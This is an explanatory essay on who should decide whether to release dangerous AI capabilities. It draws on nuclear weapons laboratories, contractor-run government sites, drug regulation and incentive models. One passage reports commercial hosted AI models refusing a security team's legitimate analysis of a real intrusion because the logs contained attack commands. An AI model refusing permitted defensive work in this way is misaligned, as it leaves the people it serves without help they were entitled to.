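# How public and mission-driven bodies decide whether to release dangerous AI capabilities

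## What a release decision is and which bodies can make it

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, the company gave access to selected partners that maintain important software and limited them to cybersecurity work (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026).

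A *release decision* is a choice about whether to make a hazardous technology, result or AI model available and, if so, to whom, when and under what conditions. Such decisions are much older than AI. Governments have had to decide who may learn how to build a nuclear weapon and whether companies may export strong encryption. Research funders have had to decide whether a laboratory may publish its method for making a virus more contagious. A space agency's decision to launch and a physics laboratory's decision to switch on a new collider don't transfer anything to anyone else, but they are similar because an organisation with a stake in going ahead has to judge whether it is safe to do so.

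With AI, the hazard usually lies in a *dangerous capability*, which is something an AI system can do that could cause severe harm if someone misused the system or it ran out of control, such as attacking computer networks or helping to make biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines model release as making a trained model available for others to use, study, modify or build into their own systems. This definition does not cover a decision to withhold a model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the broader notion of a deployment decision, which includes whether a developer releases a system at all, how, and under what conditions.

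### From full release to withholding

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) is the usual source for the list of AI release options. It has six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through a cloud service or API (an interface through which a customer's software sends requests to the developer's computers), downloadable, and fully open. A less detailed list of outcomes is enough for comparing AI with viruses or warheads.

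Full release makes the technology available to anyone who wants it. A *staged release* gives it to a small group first and wider groups later, with a decision at each step. OpenAI made the method familiar in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, whose largest version came out 264 days after the announcement, according to Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview, adding about 150 organisations in June 2026 to an initial group of roughly 50, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Restricted access limits the technology to a chosen group or set of uses, with no promise of expanding it. Withholding gives no outsiders access, and recall withdraws something already released.

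A model that outsiders cannot access may still be in use. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define *internal deployment* as making an AI system available only to the organisation that develops it. They expect developers to deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them. A rule that applies only at public release would not cover the systems that are never released.

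Some of these outcomes are final. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can revoke the release, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses. Developers can watermark weights to recognise modified copies, researchers can work out which base model a variant descends from, and platforms that distribute models can control access to what they host. These measures help people track copies but cannot recall them. Publishing a scientific result is much the same, since readers keep what they have read even if the journal retracts the paper.

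With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's machines, so the provider can enforce rules of use, monitor customers, and cut them off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes these powers as the purpose of "structured access", which means offering a capability only through an interface that the developer controls. Cutting off a customer stops further use but doesn't undo the effects of earlier use. The customer may already have used the model to find a software flaw, or somebody may have trained a rival model on its answers.

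A final release also does not take full effect at once. The Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, but its guidance recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips to run it. As Commey observes, most people can therefore download the model but cannot easily run it. This provides a little time before use becomes widespread, though the hardware barrier may fall as chips get cheaper.

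An organisation that withholds a capability can usually release it later, but it cannot undo a release. This gives decision-makers a reason to wait that is separate from any estimate of the danger. It also means that control has to operate before release. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that where nobody can reverse a decision, meaningful control exists only if someone can prevent or constrain it beforehand.

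### Two ways to be wrong

Waiting can also do harm, so there are two possible errors. *Wrongful release* is releasing a capability that does more harm than good, and *wrongful withholding* is holding back one that would do more good than harm. Whether a decision is an error depends on what would have happened anyway. If an attacker can get an equivalent tool elsewhere, withholding this one prevents little harm.

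Commey's paper makes that dependence explicit. Suppose a laboratory restricts a model that is useful for both attack and defence. Well-equipped adversaries and ordinary defenders will each get hold of a substitute sooner or later, by building one, stealing one or picking up a competitor's release. Let each group *i* find a substitute at a constant rate λᵢ per year, so that its average wait is 1/λᵢ, and let qᵢ stand for how useful the capability is to that group. Then the capability that immediate release adds for the group, as it stands *t* years later, is

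ΔCᵢ = qᵢ × e^(−λᵢt)

The exponential term is the probability that a group still lacks a substitute after a given period of restriction. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 per year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year of restriction, adversaries would have a 39% chance of still lacking the capability and defenders a 50% chance. If the capability is equally useful to both groups, releasing it then would help defenders more, because restriction has delayed them more than adversaries, even though it was meant to protect them.

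Release may still be the wrong choice. The rates are illustrative, and Commey lists the real ones among six quantities that nobody has measured. Small-time attackers have hardly any other route to the capability, so they gain almost its full value from release, and that alone can make release the worse option. When Commey ran the model over 2,048 combinations of assumptions, each of four policies (controlled access, a head start for defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions) came out best under at least one combination. I think this rules out a general presumption for or against release, at least until someone has better numbers.

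Excessive restriction has already hindered legitimate work, though the evidence is thin. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its response team had more than 17,000 recorded attacker events to analyse and turned first to commercial hosted models, which refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines. As Commey cautions, this is one incident with no controlled comparison, and it doesn't show how often such refusals happen or how much harm they do.

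### Owning, operating, approving, reviewing

"Control" of a dangerous technology can mean any of four powers: owning it, operating it, approving its release or reviewing that approval. The owner holds title to the equipment, the site or the model. The operator runs it from day to day and builds up most of the detailed knowledge. The approving body has the authority to permit or refuse release. The reviewing body examines that decision and has some power to act on what it finds.

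Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly distinguish the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. In their account, AI companies build and decide, while independent evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything. These evaluators have some power to review but none to approve. An *independent overseer* is a body that reviews or can stop an activity and has no stake in its going ahead. It may have the power to review, the power to approve, or both.

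The table shows how the powers typically fall. Real organisations depart from it in many ways.

| Type of body | Who owns | Who operates | Who approves release | Who reviews the approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial AI developer | The company, for its shareholders | The company | Its executives or board | Courts and regulators where a law applies; otherwise outsiders whom the company admits |
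| Public institution | One state, or several together | Its own public staff | Its head, or a minister | Legislatures, courts, public auditors |
| Mission-driven body | A nonprofit, or a company under a mission's control | Its own staff | Its board | Charity regulators and courts |
| GOCO facility | The state | A contractor | Usually the government agency responsible for the site | Legislatures, inspectors, public auditors |

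Public authorities own and operate a *public institution*, and as a rule they also approve its releases. A *mission-driven body* is an organisation legally bound to a stated purpose other than profit, or one controlled by such an organisation. Nonprofits work under a *non-distribution constraint*, which means they may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to the people who control them. Under this constraint, the same board still runs the organisation and approves its releases.

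At a *government-owned, contractor-operated* (GOCO) facility, the state owns the land, buildings and equipment, and a private firm, university or nonprofit runs the site under contract. The term is easy to confuse with another American one, *federally funded research and development center* (FFRDC). GOCO describes who owns a site, while FFRDC is a legal status for a privately run research body that has a long-term government sponsor and must obey strict rules on conflicts of interest.

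Government ownership and status as a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) do not always go together. The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, runs several FFRDCs from offices the government does not own. At the Pantex plant in Texas, a contractor assembles and dismantles nuclear warheads on a government site that has no FFRDC status. Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the United States designs nuclear weapons, is both government-owned and an FFRDC. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to copy the model, because state ownership lets a government change the operator and keep the laboratory, while FFRDC status limits the operator's outside interests.

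### What it takes to hold someone to account

The four powers determine who may act, but not who must answer for it afterwards. The most useful definition of *accountability* here comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an auditor, a professional body or even a journalist. It need not punish anyone, but consequences must be possible.

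Bovens classifies accountability by whom an actor answers to, who the actor is, what conduct is at issue and why the actor feels obliged to answer. A slightly adapted version that draws on other parts of his account is more useful for release decisions.

Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who made it and who must explain it. The problem is severe in AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, and they want a named person responsible for each consequential one.

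Publishing information is not enough to make an organization accountable, because it does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine the information. Anthropic's system card runs to well over 200 pages and explains a great deal, but it is written for the public at large, and none of its readers has the right, as a member of the public, to demand a better answer.

Forums judge decisions by different standards. A court looks at legality, an auditor at money or procedure, and professional peers at good practice. Sometimes the actor has not set a standard either. Anthropic states that its decision on Mythos Preview did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its written rules for managing severe risks, so a forum judging that decision would have needed another standard.

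The consequences for the actor can include fines, criminal penalties, a minister's resignation or bad publicity. The forum can sometimes also veto the actor's decision, by blocking or amending it.

Bovens treats accountability as mostly retrospective and distinguishes it from control, which can also operate in advance through orders, money or law. Being retrospective is a serious limitation when a decision cannot be reversed. A parliamentary inquiry into the publication of model weights cannot undo the release and can at most make the next decision-maker more careful. Accountability can therefore supplement a power of approval but cannot replace it.

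### The argument for public and mission-driven control

The case for giving release decisions to bodies other than commercial developers, or for making developers work more like those bodies, has five premises.

1. Commercial developers have reason to release sooner than society would want.
2. Bodies without owners to enrich have less such reason.
3. Those bodies can judge the hazard competently and without bias.
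4. Someone can hold them to account for both wrongful release and wrongful withholding.
5. The arrangement can work for private AI developers.

In Commey's notation, a private laboratory chooses the policy that maximises π − χJ, where π is profit, J is the total discounted harm over time, and χ is the share of that harm the laboratory bears. If χ is well below one, because the victims are strangers and liability is weak, the laboratory gives the harm too little weight and tends to release too much.

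Profit can also favour restriction. Commey points out that controlled access protects subscription income and keeps customers dependent, so a laboratory may restrict more than society would want. One company could make both errors, selling hosted access too early and keeping its weights closed for too long. The premise that profit favours release is most plausible where release brings in money and the damage falls on other people.

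The second premise claims only that removing owners removes the profit motive. Other motives remain, including budgets, prestige, careers and national rivalry. Competence is a separate matter, since the people who understand a hazard best often want to proceed. The argument requires only that these bodies make better decisions than a company would, but a body with good motives and poor judgement might not.

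Stronger accountability can also make an official less likely to serve citizens. *Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson 2014) examines how this happens when citizens who are fully rational but poorly informed reward the official for the wrong action. Release decisions seem prone to this problem because much of the evidence is technical or secret, and the benefits lost when a capability is wrongly withheld are hard for anyone to see. An official who expects blame only for visible disasters has a reason to withhold too often.

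A government that owns a weapons laboratory can attach conditions to the operator's contract, but it does not own Anthropic or OpenAI. In *After Mythos*, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation sponsored, Haykel argues that developers should not decide alone whether to deploy models with genuinely dangerous capabilities, and that little currently compels the next developer to show the restraint Anthropic chose to show. Rosenbacke and colleagues think a contract could start to close this gap by giving an outsider the authority to stop specified actions, and that legislation could make the arrangement last. As of October 2026, they knew of no leading laboratory that had described anyone outside the company with the power to stop any of its actions.

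## How profit, mission and blame shape the decision

Whether commercial developers release too early, and whether bodies without owners do better, depends largely on who gains from a release and who bears the consequences if it goes wrong. A simple model shows how each can get the decision wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose that releasing a capability brings society a total benefit *V* and has a probability *p* of causing a harm *H*. Society should want the release when

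V > p × H

The body that decides usually feels only part of each side. Let *g* be the share of the benefit it gains and *h* the share of the harm it bears. It will release when

g × V > h × p × H, which is the same as p < (g/h) × (V/H)

The fraction V/H is the highest risk that society should accept, and g/h measures how far the decision-maker's own limit differs from it. A body whose share of the benefit equals its share of the harm will decide correctly, even if both shares are tiny. It will release too readily if its share of the benefit is larger, and withhold too readily if its share of the harm is larger.

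Suppose releasing a capability has a total benefit of 4 and a possible harm of 1,000, measured in the same unit. A commercial developer captures 1 of the benefit as profit, and its customers and other people get the rest. If the harm occurs, the developer bears a tenth of it through lawsuits and lost business. At a risk of 0.5%, the expected harm to society is 5, which is more than the benefit of 4, so withholding the capability is better for society. But the developer expects to gain 1 and lose only 0.5, so it releases the capability.

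A public gatekeeper can make the opposite error. Suppose voters credit it with a fifth of the benefit, or 0.8, and blame it for all the harm. At a risk of 0.1%, the expected harm is 1, which is less than the total benefit of 4, so society should release the capability. The gatekeeper withholds it because the expected blame of 1 exceeds the credit of 0.8.

| Who decides | Benefit it counts | Harm it counts | Releases if the risk is below |
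|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 4 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| Commercial developer | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Public gatekeeper | 0.8 | 1,000 | 0.08% |

The developer's worst mistake does more harm than the gatekeeper's. If the developer releases at a risk just under 1%, society loses almost 6 (an expected harm of 10 minus the benefit of 4). If the gatekeeper withholds at a risk just above 0.08%, society loses almost 3.2. The loss from withholding can never exceed the benefit forgone, whereas the loss from a release grows with the size of the harm. That favours the gatekeeper where the harm could be extreme. But if most capabilities carry a low risk, the gatekeeper will err more often, and its smaller losses may add up to more.

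The share of harm that a company bears can also vary with the size of the accident. In *Preparing for the Improbable*, Dubin and Rothwell studied the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on insurance for nuclear accidents. They note that an accident could cost a reactor's owner more than it cost the public, as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island showed, while Chernobyl showed how large the damage outside a plant could be. An owner may therefore have too little reason to prevent catastrophes, despite having good reason to prevent ordinary accidents. They found that premiums based on each reactor's risk would produce more safety than charging all owners the same amount.

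### When a rival is about to release

At a risk of 2%, the developer in the example would hold back, because its expected cost of 2 exceeds its gain of 1. Now suppose a rival is about to release an equivalent product. A second release would raise the risk from 2% to 2.5%, and sharing the market would cut the developer's gain to 0.6. Suppose also that a disaster would cost the developer 100 whoever caused it, because public anger and new laws would hit the whole industry. The developer's own release now adds only half a percentage point of risk. That is an expected cost of 0.5, which is less than its gain of 0.6, so it releases.

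For society, that half point adds 5 to the expected harm, more than the capability's entire benefit. If both developers release, each can expect to lose 1.9 (0.6 minus 2.5), whereas both would break even by withholding. Each would withhold if it trusted the other to do the same, so believing that a rival will release can be enough to cause the release both wanted to avoid.

The extra harm disappears if everyone who wants the capability already has a substitute, which can happen in Commey's model. The reasoning does not require profit, since a nonprofit that wants influence over the industry, or a government that fears falling behind another country, could replace the 0.6 with its own stake.

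### What the nonprofit form removes

The best-known economic case for trusting nonprofits is the theory of *contract failure*, which the American legal scholar Henry Hansmann published in 1980. It concerns situations where people cannot easily check what they have paid for. A donor to famine relief abroad cannot easily see whether the food arrives, and a family may not be able to judge a relative's nursing care. A for-profit provider could skimp and pay the savings to its owners. The non-distribution constraint bars nonprofits from making such payments, so people who cannot check the work have more reason to trust them. Hansmann (1981), in *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law*, illustrates the theory with services that a third party pays for, public goods and complex personal services.

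The public cannot watch a laboratory's safety tests any better than a donor can watch a distant relief operation, but the theory of contract failure has always been too narrow to cover both cases equally well. In a reply to a critic, Hansmann stressed that contract failure is much weaker for nonprofits that earn their income by selling services than for those funded by donations. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* goes further and limits the theory to donors, arguing that nonprofits built around customers solve a different problem. A nonprofit laboratory that sells access to its models would be closer to the nonprofits that sell services, and the strangers whom a release might hurt are neither its donors nor its customers.

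*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than companies. It argues that simply comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain by cheating is a mistake. One reason for caution is that the harm each organization bears also matters. For example, a nonprofit that gains half as much from a release as a company does, but bears only a quarter as much of the harm, will accept twice the risk.

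### Safety that a contract cannot specify

A government can run a facility with its own employees or hire a private operator. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models this choice, using prisons as its main example. It assumes that no contract can cover everything, so whoever has "residual control" of the facility decides what the contract leaves open.

In the model, a manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. The value of the service to society, *B*, and its running cost, *C*, are

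B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

Here c(e) is the money that cost-cutting saves, b(e) is the quality it destroys, and β(i) is the net gain from quality improvements. Both sides can observe these effects, but neither can prove them to a court, so the contract cannot attach rewards or penalties to them. Each unit of effort costs the manager one unit.

From society's point of view, cost-cutting should stop when one more unit of effort saves just one unit after subtracting the lost quality, or c′(e) − b′(e) = 1. A private contractor keeps the whole saving and ignores the lost quality, so it cuts too far, stopping only when c′(e) = 1. It also does too little to improve quality, because it must negotiate with the government for payment and gets only half the gain.

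A public manager needs the government's permission to cut costs or improve quality, so the two sides take lost quality into account before any cost-cutting goes ahead. But the manager receives at most half the net gain, and less if the government could hire a replacement to carry out the same ideas. Public managers therefore do too little of both. Private operation always costs less in this model, but its quality may be higher or lower. Public operation is clearly better only if cost-cutting destroys almost as much value as it saves, and if either quality improvements matter little or public managers have nearly as much reason as private ones to make them.

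An AI contractor could satisfy every testing clause in its contract while using fewer or less experienced testers. Hart and colleagues worry about this kind of saving. But in their model, private operators are better suited to safety research, because it needs new ideas. They divide military work in a similar way. They prefer private weapons makers, because a contract can specify how a weapon must perform and innovation is valuable, but they want the armed forces and nuclear stockpiles in public hands. A government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but it could not act against a private owner until the owner broke the contract, which might be too late. The same concern applies to any AI release that nobody can reverse.

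Hart and colleagues observe that a government can own a prison and sell a company the right to run it for a number of years, which gives the company residual control for that time. Similarly, a state that owned an AI laboratory but let its contractor settle every unforeseen question would still get a private contractor's incentives, unless it countered them with something like the award fees in contracts for American weapons laboratories.

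Even written terms need someone to enforce them. Hart and colleagues cite a government report on an immigration detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, which the company ESMOR ran until a riot in 1995. ESMOR told its guards not to share information with the immigration officials working on the premises. It also encouraged the immigration agency to reassign an officer who had complained about the centre's performance. The agency did not do all it could to enforce the contract.

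The basic model assumes a government that serves the public. When Hart and colleagues relax this assumption, a politician who takes bribes privatises too much, and one who rewards supporters with public jobs privatises too little. The model also assumes that public managers are easier to replace, which weakens their incentives. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* instead attributes their weak incentives to their lack of control and the looser budgets that result. If that is right, job security alone would not strengthen the incentives of managers at a public laboratory.

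### Motives that survive without profit

Public laboratories have no shareholders, but prestige can give them as strong a motive to announce a result as a company has to sell it. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) notes that scientists win honours and prizes for being original and being first.

*Agents Without Principals* argues that a nonprofit without shareholders demanding profits can become inefficient or divert money to activities its supporters would refuse to fund if they could see them. The waste may exceed the profits a company would have paid out. A laboratory that depends on yearly grants also has a reason to show results before the next funding decision.

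National rivalry can lead scientists to share dangerous ideas they had firmly intended to keep secret. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. According to Bostrom and co-authors, he first vowed to tell no one, but when war broke out he confided in colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. This started the British atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

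Finally, people devoted to a mission may overestimate the good their work will do. In the worked example, a selfless body might count all the benefit and all the harm but believe the benefit is 12 when it is really 4. It would then accept any risk below 1.2%, a looser limit than the profit-seeking developer's 1%.

### The most optimistic of several deciders

When any one of several bodies can release something harmful on its own, there can be too many releases even if every body is unbiased and wants only the common good. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*. If each body judges the value of a release independently, some will overestimate it and others will underestimate it. The cautious bodies cannot stop the others, so whether the release happens depends on the highest estimate.

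In their model, *N* agents estimate the true net value *V*\* of an action, each with an independent random error. *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, so F(x) is the chance that an error falls below x. An agent acts if its estimate is above zero. For a harmful action, the probability that at least one agent goes ahead is

P = 1 − F(−V\*)^N

If an action has a true value of −1 and agents estimate that value with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1, a single agent will wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent wrongly goes ahead is about 50% with four agents and about 82% with ten. Replacing ten companies with ten well-meaning nonprofits would not solve this problem.

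The same arithmetic applies in reverse to vetoes. If an action has a true value of +1 and any of four bodies can block it, there is about a 50% chance that at least one will. Requiring more approvals therefore reduces wrongful release but increases wrongful withholding.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents pool their information, require a higher estimated value before acting alone, or leave the decision to a vote or an institution. In one version of their model, the best threshold for acting alone rises from 0.54 with two agents to 1 with four. A majority vote does well in their calculations because one extreme estimate cannot decide it. National laws can help within a country, but the most optimistic government can still permit what others forbid.

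Bostrom and colleagues concede that lone dissenters have often done good. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access presumably would not have. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that some other pressure towards conformity may have made unilateral action useful in the past. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its objection on their concession.

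For AI, the assumption that errors are independent may be the weaker point. Developers that rely on similar tests and read the same research will tend to make the same mistakes, so each additional developer adds less danger than the formula implies. The curse applies most directly to published weights, because one release is enough to make a capability available to everyone.

### Blame and drug approval

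Drug regulation offers some evidence of how fear of blame affects gatekeepers. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from the free-market foundation FEE, argues that this fear gives the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a reason to delay new medicines. If the FDA approves a bad drug, newspapers can identify some of the victims, but if it rejects or delays a good one, the people who die without it go unnoticed, in what the commentary calls an "invisible graveyard". This case fits Gersen and Stephenson's warning about officials who answer to poorly informed citizens.

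By one estimate, the usual standard of proof for new drugs is too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others. Trials conventionally accept a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) used data on how much illness and death each disease causes to find the threshold that would minimise the expected harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and which the paper treats as having no existing therapy, the best threshold was 27.9%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, even 2.5% was too lenient.

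We would expect a regulator that feared only visible disasters to be too strict in both cases. The mixed result suggests that applying one standard to very different hazards is at least part of the problem. The calculation also depends on how bad one considers each type of error, and it cannot show why the FDA uses its standard.

### Reactors under new owners

Nuclear power provides a test of whether a stronger profit motive makes operators careless. After the United States restructured its electricity markets in the late 1990s and early 2000s, price-regulated utilities sold about half the country's commercial reactors to independent companies that charged market prices for power. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

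*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares the change in safety at reactors that utilities sold with the change at those they kept. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes industry-wide trends, and Hausman also adjusted for differences such as plant size and technology. Fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction all became less frequent at the sold reactors relative to the others. Workers' exposure to radiation also fell. The estimates are noisy because such events are rare, but Hausman concludes that safety did not worsen and may have improved. Earlier research by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, which Hausman cites, found that the sales raised electricity generation by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

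Hausman's explanation is that profit gave owners a reason to run reactors safely. A reactor selling power at market prices earned large operating profits while it ran, and its owner lost that income if an incident shut it down. Utilities whose regulated prices covered their costs had less to lose from a shutdown.

The safety improvement is uncertain. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and method. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. This weakens the claim that the sales made reactors safer, but it is not evidence that the sales made them more dangerous.

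The sales also did not amount to a switch from public to private ownership. Benson (2019) explains in *Unbundling the Atom* that "public utility" describes a company's function, and many such utilities have private owners. Hausman mainly compares stronger and weaker profit incentives, which provides little evidence on whether publicly owned plants comply better with safety rules. Benson also found that market reforms greatly improved reactor reliability in the United States and Canada but brought modest gains or none elsewhere, so the effect of an ownership change probably depends on the market and rules around it.

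Hausman adds that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, and that owners have too little reason to prevent one because their liability is limited. The favourable result depends on a regulator strong enough to close unsafe plants, and it might not hold for a plant already near closure, whose owner has few future profits to protect. An AI developer that sells hosted access has a similar reason to avoid incidents that would take its service offline. It has much less financial reason to prevent harm that leaves its business running, such as an attack by someone using weights it has published.

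## Government-owned laboratories run by contractors

Private organisations have designed and built America's nuclear weapons since 1943, on government-owned sites and almost entirely with government money. They have worked under several kinds of contract, both for-profit and nonprofit. Theirs is the longest available record of the results when a government owns a hazardous facility and hires someone else to run it.

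### Wartime origins

The US Army began hiring private firms to run government munitions plants in 1940, and the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, extended this arrangement to research. The University of California provided the employees and managers for the government-owned laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, as Sandia National Laboratories explains in a short history of the model. The government had little choice but to use contractors because, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025), neither the scientists who understood the bomb's physics nor the engineers who could manufacture it worked for the federal government.

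Davis's *GOCO History in DOE* recounts how Congress, after a long debate, put nuclear weapons under a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, rather than the military departments. The commission started work in 1947 and kept the contractors. The Department of Energy inherited them in 1977, and since 2000 a semi-autonomous agency within the department, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), has overseen the weapons sites.

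The department now does most of its work through contractors, an arrangement that began as an emergency measure. Sixteen of its seventeen national laboratories are GOCO, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage*. The contractors employ about 100,000 people, and the department itself employs about 14,000.

### What the contract hands over

The Department of Energy has contractors run its laboratories under a *management and operating contract*, which no other federal agency uses. In 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission compared its relationship with the contractors to that between an industrial company and its branch offices. The commission set the objectives, had full access to information about the work, and could impose whatever controls it thought necessary. The contractors were supposed to use their own initiative within those limits.

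The division of work is still roughly the same. The department chooses the subjects a laboratory works on and the results it wants, and assigns the work piece by piece. The contractor hires the staff, runs the experiments and maintains the site. Federal procurement rules bar the contractor's employees from supervising government personnel or determining basic government policy.

The winning bidder usually has to set up a separate company solely to run the site, with a guarantee from its parent company. The new company can take outside work only if the contract allows it. When the contract changes hands, most of the workforce stays and moves to the new contractor, so the laboratory keeps its experts.

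The government must approve hazardous work in advance. Before a nuclear facility starts up, the contractor analyses the accidents that could happen there and proposes operating limits to prevent them. The Department of Energy reviews the analysis, sets conditions and approves it. The contractor then works within the limits and can make small changes without asking, but it must go back to the department if a change raises a safety question that the approved analysis does not cover. The department therefore approves the hazards of work that it ordered. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an outside body, can advise the department but cannot give it orders.

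In practice, the line between operator and approver shifts. *Evolving the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (Barela, Ho and colleagues, 2022), an internal review for NNSA, found that decisions about accepting risk had drifted from the sites to headquarters. It also found that roles overlapped and that people at several levels had become averse to risk. The review recommended returning operational decisions to the contractors and the government's local field offices, and holding them responsible for the outcome.

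### Secrets that belong to the state

The operator has much less freedom over what leaves the laboratory. The Atomic Energy Act places three kinds of information in a category called *Restricted Data*: how to design, make or use nuclear weapons, how to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, and how to use these materials to generate energy. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, until the government removes it from the category. Most other government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them.

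A physicist at Los Alamos must submit a paper on a sensitive subject for review before publishing it. The reviewers may work for the contractor, but they apply guides that the government writes, and the contractor cannot declassify anything on its own authority. The Department of Energy may release Restricted Data if it judges that publication would not pose an undue risk to national defence and security. For data that mainly concern the military use of weapons, the Defense Department must also agree, and the president settles disputes between the two.

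The Act requires the department to review its secrets continuously, which offers some protection against wrongful withholding. But it sets no date when secrecy ends, and the results depend heavily on who is in charge. In 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary revealed 204 nuclear tests that earlier administrations had never announced.

Similar rules apply to inventions. A 1980 law lets universities and other nonprofits claim ownership of what they invent under government contracts, but the Department of Energy may keep ownership of inventions from its weapons and naval propulsion programmes.

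The government has also tried to apply the Act to people who had never worked in a weapons laboratory. In 1979 it persuaded a federal judge to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the journalist Howard Morland had pieced together from interviews and unclassified sources. The judge reasoned that a mistaken ruling for the magazine might be irreversible. Within months a Wisconsin newspaper printed similar information, the government dropped the case, and the article appeared. No higher court ruled on whether the state can own a secret that a private citizen works out independently. The episode shows that withholding information achieves little once others can find a substitute, as in Commey's model.

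Much of the laboratories' work is ordinary science that appears in journals, but the government decides whether to release the dangerous part.

### What the operator earns

Operators receive several kinds of payment, and each gives them a different reason to do the work well.

| Payment | How the operator gets it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reimbursement | The government repays allowable costs | Little of the operator's own money is at risk |
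| Fixed fee | The parties agree the sum in advance | Income does not depend on the year's rating |
| Award fee | The government rates performance and pays accordingly | The operator has reason to please whoever does the rating |
| Contract extension | Good ratings earn additional years | The operator has reason to look beyond the current year |

Some operators have worked without a fee. In 1949 President Truman asked the telephone company AT&T to take over Sandia, the laboratory in New Mexico that engineers the non-nuclear parts of warheads. AT&T ran it until 1993, charging only its costs. The company also had reason to stay on good terms with Washington, because a few months before Truman's request the Justice Department had filed an antitrust suit that threatened to separate it from its manufacturing arm, Western Electric. When AT&T withdrew, the contract went to Martin Marietta, soon to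 become part of Lockheed Martin, and the no-profit arrangement ended.

Policy still treats laboratories differently from production sites. According to the Department of Energy, officials must first decide whether a laboratory's operator should get a fee at all. If so, the fee normally cannot exceed 75% of what the operator of a comparable production site would get.

Each year the government writes a plan with goals for the contractor, and at the end of the year it publishes a rating for each goal and sets the award fee. NNSA's *Y-12 FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report* (2026) is a recent example, for a uranium plant in Tennessee. Under federal rules, an "Excellent" rating earns more than 90% of the available award fee, "Satisfactory" earns at most half, and "Unsatisfactory" earns nothing. The U.S. Code's *Publication of contractor performance evaluations leading to award fees* requires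 NNSA to make these evaluations public as far as practicable, in a format that allows comparison between sites. Few private companies publish such candid assessments of their own management.

The sums can vary a lot from year to year. Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025* reports that the operator of the Savannah River Site in South Carolina earned about $13 million of a possible $32 million that year for goals with defined milestones.

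A contract extension may be worth more than any single year's fee. In one of the department's sample clauses, a laboratory operator starts with a five-year contract that can grow to twenty years. Two consecutive "Outstanding" ratings add two years, and each further consecutive one adds another. An "Excellent" rating leaves the length unchanged, and a "Good" rating removes a year. A serious failure can remove up to three of the years already earned. Because the extra years have value, the department expects the operator to accept a lower fee, usually 5% to 15% less.

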